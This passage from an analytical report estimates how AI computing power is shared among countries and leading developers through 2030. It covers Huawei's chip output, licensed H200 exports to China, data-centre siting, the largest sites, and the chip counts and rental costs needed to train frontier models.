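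The 1% figure is more a low scenario than a forecast. It leaves out smuggled HBM and the slower kinds of memory that half of Huawei's chips use in 2026, although Huawei's published plans don't include such memory for its later AI chips. Epoch AI also calculates a deliberately extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

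Huawei's output, measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, is forecast to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Running models often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it can calculate, so a forecast in H100-equivalents somewhat understates what Huawei's chips can contribute to that work. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably achieve a smaller share of their rated speed.

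Epoch AI makes only a rough calculation for 2030. If China's HBM production grows 18-fold from the end of 2026, which Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be 8 to 13% of the capacity added worldwide if the world market merely stayed at its 2028 level, which is about 143 million H100-equivalents at the growth rate above.

### Licensed H200 sales

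China could also buy more chips from Nvidia. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip that does arithmetic about as fast as the H100. A Commerce Department rule issued in January 2026 lets officials approve exports case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X.

Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) quotes the department's summary of the rule's conditions. An applicant must show that the sale won't reduce the chip production capacity available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. Exports also can't exceed half the volume the seller ships to customers for use in the United States.

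*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank IFP, estimates from past sales that the cap allows between 787,000 and one million H200s. IFP says this is about four times the computing power that China could manufacture in 2026. That implies China could produce only about 250,000 H100-equivalents, far below Epoch AI's later estimate of 880,000 for Huawei alone. If Epoch AI's figure is right, a million H200s would roughly double China's supply of new chips.

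A million H200s would be only about 3% of the computing capacity added worldwide in 2026. They could also reduce American additions by more than they raised Chinese ones. According to IFP, making 100,000 new H200s uses memory that could otherwise go into about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, a Blackwell chip, so each H200 deprives American buyers of about 1.7 times its computing power. This trade-off applies only to newly made H200s. Nvidia already had about 950,000 in stock in March, and IFP found only weak evidence that American customers wanted them at current prices.

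Approvals for H200 exports came easily, but on 14 July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the chips, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing also requires import licences, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries under them in August. The United States allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Those kept outside would count towards China's owned or used share, but not its hosted share.

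Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November. At IFP's price of $27,000 per chip for Chinese orders, that would equal about 89,000 H200s. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter.

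Nvidia has since stopped these shipments, and its forecast for the next quarter includes no data centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026). The next day, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals took six months and included AMD's chips. Based on the sales estimate above, Nvidia's third-quarter deliveries equalled about a tenth of the approved number, so approvals are a poor guide to China's future share.

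A rough estimate of China's additions in 2026 is 1.9 million H100-equivalents, about 6% of the world's additions. Huawei contributes 880,000 and other Chinese designers perhaps 220,000, based on Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei makes 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. Smugglers may have brought in 700,000, and the licensed H200s add about 90,000. The Chinese government's own series gives a similar share, about 7% for the year to June 2026.

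### Where companies will build data centres

Power and permits could limit the United States more than chips do. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, models how much an identical 100-megawatt AI data center would be worth to its owner in each of ten countries. The model counts revenue and costs over twelve years, plus the value of the site at the end. It assumes that customers pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip and that the chips are busy 70% of the time.

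The value of a site depends heavily on how soon it opens. A one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, more than 5% of its value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million, and a 20% tariff on servers costs $172 million if buyers bear 60% of it. Land and labour matter less because most of the money goes on chips and other computing equipment, which cost about the same everywhere.

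| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
| --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These times are averages of two scenarios, one in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas turbines until the connection is ready. They are counted from when a project has its main permits and has settled how it will get power. They also assume a fairly favourable location within each country, such as Texas in the United States. They may therefore be too short for places where local opposition or early planning delays projects.

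The UAE ranks first and the United States second, but an extra year of delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, India and Canada. The ranking leaves out the effects of the war with Iran. In a separate scenario with a long war, the UAE falls to sixth, and a site there is worth 7.8% less than one in the United States.

The Carnegie model compares the value of one site in each country. It leaves out China and doesn't estimate how many sites each country could power, so it doesn't forecast national shares. The differences between countries are small compared with the uncertainty about demand. A 5% rise in revenue would increase a site's value by about 8.5%, while the UAE's advantage over the United States is 3.5%. Companies that expect such returns may build wherever they can find power, including in countries that rank low.

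Even so, the model gives a good reason to doubt that the American fraction of additions will stay at 78%. If delays lowered that fraction to 70% from mid-2026 to the end of 2028, the American share of world capacity would end the period at about 70%. That would be lower than in mid-2026, even though American capacity would have grown more than eightfold.

### What would make each forecast fail

If recent additions continued in the same proportions, the shares of AI computing power by location would develop as follows.

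| | Share in mid-2026 | Share of recent additions | Share at the end of 2028 | Bessent's forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72% | 78% | 77% | 80% |
| China | 10% | about 7% | about 7% | 15% |
| All others | 18% | about 15% | about 15% | 5% |

Bessent's figure for the United States would be wrong by only three percentage points, but his figures for other countries would be far off. The rest of the world would end up with 5% only if it received about 3% of the added capacity. The data centres planned in the Middle East alone would hold about 14 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world's projected stock in 2028. The United States could still reach 80% if many of those projects stall and American ones open on time, but not if American companies have to move more of their building abroad to find power.

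The forecast is much more likely to come true if shares are measured by ownership, because American companies already hold at least 78% of capacity. It is almost impossible if they are measured by data centre power. The United States has 50% by that measure, and to reach 80% by 2028, the world's capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold even if every new megawatt were added in the United States. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres' electricity use to grow only about 2.3-fold between 2024 and 2030.

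Wu's 30% figure can hold for AI chips only if China's share of newly added computing capacity rises from about 7% to more than 30%. If the world market stayed at its 2028 level, 30% of the capacity added in 2030 would be about 43 million H100-equivalents. Even if Huawei supplied 18 million, which is Epoch AI's optimistic estimate, China would need another 25 million from other Chinese designers or from abroad. That is about 25 times the largest number of H200s that the American rule seems to allow.

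Including ordinary servers wouldn't help much. If AI servers provide 90% of computing capacity in 2030, slightly less than CAICT expects, and China has half of all ordinary servers, it still needs a share $x$ of AI capacity such that

$$0.9x + 0.1 \times 50 = 30, \qquad x \approx 28\%$$

Wu's forecast is most plausible as a share of data centre power. If China started from McKinsey's figure of 24% and the world total doubled by 2030, China would need 36% of the new capacity to meet the forecast. It could do that even with slow chips.

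## Who has enough computing capacity to train a frontier model

If recent trends continue, China will hold about 7% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2028, or nearly 19 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly three times what the largest training run expected that year would need. A small national share can therefore be enough to train a frontier model, though even a larger share can fail to be enough if the chips are scattered among many owners or in use for other work.

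### What one training run needs

The number of chips needed for a run is

$$N = \frac{C}{s\,u\,t}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOP, $s$ is the chip's peak speed, $u$ is the fraction of that peak it actually reaches (its utilisation), and $t$ is the length of the run in seconds. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, a reasonable assumption for a large run, one H100 performs this much computation in 90 days:

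$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 3.1 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}$$

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That much computation would take about 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. Those chips would make up 0.8% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip sellers had delivered by the end of 2025.

Newer models probably took more computation to train. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, and 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a 2028 frontier model.

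| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | Share of the world's stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 0.8% of 20 million (end of 2025) |
| Frontier model of 2026 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 420,000 | 1.3% of 31 million (mid-2026) |
| Frontier model of 2028 | 2 × 10^28 | 6.4 million | 2.4% of 265 million (end of 2028) |

The last two stocks are extrapolations from chip sales. The share rises because frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, while the stock of chips grows about threefold or less.

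These chip counts could easily be off by a factor of two. Training entirely at 8 bits instead of 16 would halve them, and so would doubling the length of the run. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later with better chips and methods can overtake one that is still training. Once they stop getting longer, developers would have to use more chips at a time or spread a run over several clusters.

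Few countries with 2% of the world's capacity can train a frontier model, although that share is enough on this arithmetic. The chips also have to work together. During training, each chip handles part of the calculation and repeatedly exchanges results with the others, so slow links leave them all waiting. One developer also has to control the chips and keep them free for weeks or months. A national total doesn't measure how well the chips are connected or whether one developer can use them for that long.

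### The largest sites

The size of individual sites is a better guide to who can train a frontier model. Using Epoch AI's data, Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 very large AI data centres were running or under construction in July 2026, three of them in China. All the sites together had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of all deployed AI computing power. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million, well above the 31 million estimated from sales for that date, so the 12 million may include chips not yet installed.

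By September Epoch AI was tracking 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and still only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart made from the same data, warns that the Chinese count reflects what outsiders can verify rather than how much companies are building in China.

The five largest sites that Epoch AI knew of in late November 2026 were all in the United States.

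| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 769,000 |

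Using all its chips, each of these sites could repeat the Grok 4 run in under three weeks and complete the 2026 run in 50 days or less. In practice they would take longer. Three companies share Colossus 2, and Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one site, whether or not fast links connect them.

The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion campus should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Even at that size, it would need about five months, rather than 90 days, to finish the 2028 training run at 16-bit precision.

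One of China's largest known sites is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's running capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye started with satellite images, in which the northern buildings had few cooling towers and so probably hold ordinary servers. Four other buildings had dense cooling equipment. Cottier and Bye calculated that it could cool 286 megawatts of computers, based on the type, size and number of units. Moving fans showed that three of these four buildings were in use.

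Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates which chips were at the site from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between a sale and installation. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The paper also allows for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76% in the area.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the capacity of Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August, and Horinger had about 7% of that. By late November Colossus 2 had grown, and Horinger had closer to 5.5% of its capacity. The fourth building should bring Horinger to 104,000 H100-equivalents in December, and a fifth to 141,000 in early 2028. With Horinger's present chips at 40% utilisation, a run the size of Grok 4's would take six months there and 10 days at Colossus 2. The 2026 run would take 15 months at Horinger and 26 days at Colossus 2.

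Horinger may not be China's largest site. Cottier and Bye name two others that probably match or slightly exceed it, VNET's site in Ulanqab and another Huawei site in Wuhu. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei also has about 130,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's data from June. None of these comes near the capacity of the American sites in the table.

Electricity and buildings don't explain the gap. In August Horinger's computers had 18% of the power capacity of those at Colossus 2 but only 7% of the computing power, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. China can also build quickly. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes the Galaxy campus, also in Ulanqab, which has a planned capacity of 800 megawatts. The developer finished the first 120 megawatts within a year, at a fifth of American costs. With chips as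 efficient as Horinger's, the whole campus would hold about 380,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for the 2026 run. With the chips in Colossus 2, it would hold about 940,000.

### How much the leading developers use

Most frontier developers don't own all the chips they train on, so ownership data doesn't show how much computing capacity they can use. OpenAI, the best documented of them, disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses the power needs of each generation of Nvidia chips to convert these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 leads to a similar estimate.

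OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. The range comes mainly from uncertainty about how many of the chips sold were already running. OpenAI's share was 11% if running capacity totaled 16 million H100-equivalents, and 14% if it totaled 12 million.

The estimates for the other leading developers are rougher.

| Developer | H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (millions) | Fraction needed for the 2026 run |
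| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | 21% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 25% |
| Meta's AI lab | about 1.2 | 36% |
| Anthropic | 1 or more | up to 42% |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 to 70% |

Together they had about 6.5 million, or roughly 40% of the 16 million. The Google and Meta figures assume that each lab gets roughly half of its parent company's chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which includes running its own models for business customers. Meta uses a large share of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

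A developer also can't put all its computing capacity into one run, because it has to serve users and experiment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that developers use a lot of computing power to test training methods on a smaller scale before they commit to a long and costly run. If, for illustration, this other work took three-quarters of a developer's capacity, the developer would need 1.7 million H100-equivalents in all to carry out the 2026 run. That is as much as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and about as much as all Chinese companies had together, including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips.

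xAI made the largest known run with the least capacity of the five, so the total a developer has is a poor predictor of how big its biggest run will be. Capacity also changes hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year.

The leading developers are taking a growing share of the world's computing power. OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's total. If they kept growing a third faster than everyone else, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. They couldn't keep that up for long, because their growth would soon depend on how fast the whole industry can make chips. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026)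 describes a database of developers' capacity that Epoch AI launched in September 2026. The database should show whether the leading developers' share is rising in this way.

### Chinese developers and rented chips

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has projected that in December 2026 the top five American developers will have, on average, ten times as much computing power as the top five Chinese developers. This comparison is more useful than national shares for judging who can train a frontier model, because it leaves out chips that belong to banks, small cloud companies and universities.

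The figures above make a tenfold gap between leading American and Chinese developers plausible. The five American developers averaged about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Chinese companies had about 1.76 million in total, including smuggled chips. If the five largest Chinese developers used half of that, they averaged about 175,000, and the gap was sevenfold. China's official figure for AI capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. If the American developers all matched OpenAI's fourfold growth, a year at those rates would widen the gap to between 10 and 11 times.

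Rentals abroad complicate the comparison, especially those of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia, for example, add to China's used share but not to its hosted or owned share. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026, six times as many as Horinger. Epoch AI's data don't include the names of its users. If one Chinese developer rented all of it, the average for the five companies would rise by 98,000, and the sevenfold gap in the example would shrink to less than fivefold.

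*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent commercially. It first subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that offer no cloud services, which leaves about 16 million, and then subtracts those that cloud companies have set aside for the leading American developers. The remaining 9 million is eight times what Chinese companies officially owned, although much of it was presumably rented to other customers in small amounts. Training a frontier model requires hundreds of thousands of linked chips from one provider, and the American government could order an American provider to stop renting to the developer.

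### The models each country has trained

Records of actual training runs can be used to check these capacity estimates. The United States and China account for nearly all the training compute in Poleg's tally, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models up to August 2026. When a model's developers come from several countries, Poleg divides its training compute equally among them, regardless of how much each contributed. The tally leaves out models without a compute estimate. Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models since early 2025, most of which are American, so recent American totals are probably too low.

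Few developers publish their training compute, and Epoch AI labels its figures by how confident it is in them. It gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but calls the estimate speculative, because it rests on guesses about how the model compares with earlier ones. Its figure for ByteDance's Doubao-pro has better support, because it uses the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Training Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a twentieth of Grok 4's total and equivalent to running about 8,000 H100s for 90 days. Doubao-pro is an older model, so this figure doesn't show what ByteDance could train now.

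China has a larger share of the world's large-scale AI models than of its AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes over half of all known large-scale models to the United States and a quarter to China, with 45 from the European Union and 41 from the United Kingdom. Epoch AI has used 10^23 FLOP as its threshold for a large-scale model, an amount of computation that 32 H100s can perform in 90 days. The count therefore gives equal weight to Grok 4 and to models that took a five-thousandth as much computation. It also doesn't show where the chips used to train the models were. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, but most of Google's large AI data centres are in the United States.

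Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a better test of whether a developer is at the frontier. The first such model was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If the trend Epoch AI describes continues, there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A training run of this size takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Many companies will be able to afford one, but by then the frontier will have moved well beyond 10^26 FLOP.

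### Scarce chips and efficient models

Many people in American policy and industry think that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains export controls as a way to restrict China's supply of chips while American investment widens the gap. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, and experts quoted in the paper expect a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, another think tank, adds that capacity determines how many experiments a developer can run and how widely it can deploy a model. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies are well ahead and mainly have to avoid helping China catch up, but it competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it supports.

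Chinese models, however, are not far behind. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware) on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports a longer estimated lag of up to nine months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the frontier.

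These delays can be compared with the gap in computing power. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that is $L$ months behind is using the training compute of leaders from $L$ months earlier, which is smaller than today's by a factor of

$$5^{L/12}$$

A lag of six and a half months corresponds to a 2.4-fold gap in computing power, and a lag of nine months to a 3.3-fold gap. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power should be about 17 months behind. Chinese developers therefore seem to get three to four times as much out of their computing power as this simple model predicts. The comparison is rough because it assumes that both sides spend the same fraction of their capacity on training, and it judges the lag partly by a single skill.

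Better design is part of the explanation. Standard language models compare each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs save computation with sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others, and with hybrid designs that mix such comparisons with methods that need less computation. A model can also save computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. According to the LessWrong article, a model that uses an eighth of its parameters for each token gets about three times as much out of its training compute as one that uses them all, and a model that uses a thirtieth gets about six times as much.

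More efficient methods get more out of each chip, but developers still need the chips. American developers can use the same designs, many of which Chinese labs have published, on far more chips. The methods narrow the gap only while one side lacks them, or when a follower can skip experiments that the leader had to run.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another part of the explanation. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) say it isn't the only reason for the companies' progress. The House committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Chan considers the practice serious but says it can improve a model only so much and doesn't fully explain how good the Chinese models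 are. Neither gives a way to measure how much of the progress comes from distillation. If the committee is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking the practice. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation as one of three reasons this may happen, along with export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips and their software.

Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia chips for training when they can get them, because the software for domestic chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. One sign of change is the delivery company Meituan's claim, examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If each chip matched an Ascend 910C and reached 40% utilisation, the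 cluster could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4. Real utilisation on domestic chips is probably lower.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI trained it on more data. Some observers suspect that the other developers had found improvements in method that xAI lacked.

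On this evidence, computing power limits who can be first to train at a new scale, but having less of it has not kept others from producing a similar model within months. That could change as training runs grow. To stay about six and a half months behind the leaders in 2028 at the same efficiency, a Chinese developer would need about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for 90 days. If it were three times as efficient as the leaders, it would still need 900,000, more than six times the capacity expected at Horinger that year.

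Running models for users also takes computing power, but a shortage at home matters less for Chinese developers of open-weight models, because anyone can run those models. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips in American cloud data centres also serve Chinese models. The developers earn little from this use. China's six leading AI companies have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they have less money to train their next models.

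### Options for other countries

Countries other than the United States and China have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, or some 5.6 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, which is 13 times what the 2026 run requires. But American companies run perhaps half of it, and its users are often foreign too. Hosting a site that foreign companies own or use gives a country no right to train on it. The Sines campus in Portugal should grow from 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 in September 2027, enough for the 2026 run, but its chips are listed as owned by Nscale, a British company, and used by Microsoft. OpenAI is the listed user of the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates.

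A government or company without its own chips can rent them. Carnegie's model of data centre values uses an assumed price of $10 an hour for a GB200, or about $4 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that price, renting chips for 90 days would cost the following.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-equivalents | Rental cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 (exceeded by GPT-4 in 2023) | 3,200 | $28 million |
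| 10^26 | 32,000 | $280 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 160,000 | $1.4 billion |
| 1.3 × 10^27 (frontier model of 2026) | 420,000 | $3.6 billion |

Many governments could pay even the last of these amounts. Experiments, failed attempts and staff would make the real cost several times higher, and by May 2026 rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. Finding a provider with 420,000 linked chips to spare would be harder than paying for them, because OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to rent the same chips, often on multi-year contracts.

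Several countries could pool their capacity instead. If American companies run half of the 5.6 million, the 2026 run would take 15% of the rest. The partners would have to build a shared site or connect sites in different countries well enough for one run. They would also have to agree on who uses the capacity and when, and clear other work off the chips for months. As single sites become too small, leading developers may start to spread runs over several clusters, and their techniques would make pooling easier.

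Many more countries could train a smaller model. Japan's public ABCI 3.0 machine, with its 6,128 H200 chips, could perform about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, nearly twice the 10^25 threshold that GPT-4 was the first to cross. The resulting model should be considerably better than GPT-4 was, because developers now get more out of each FLOP.

Adapting an open-weight model to a local language or a public service takes far less computation than training a new one. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and the House committee warns that ordinary tests may miss differences in how they behave and how secure they are. A country that relies on them also cannot be sure that their developers will keep releasing new ones.
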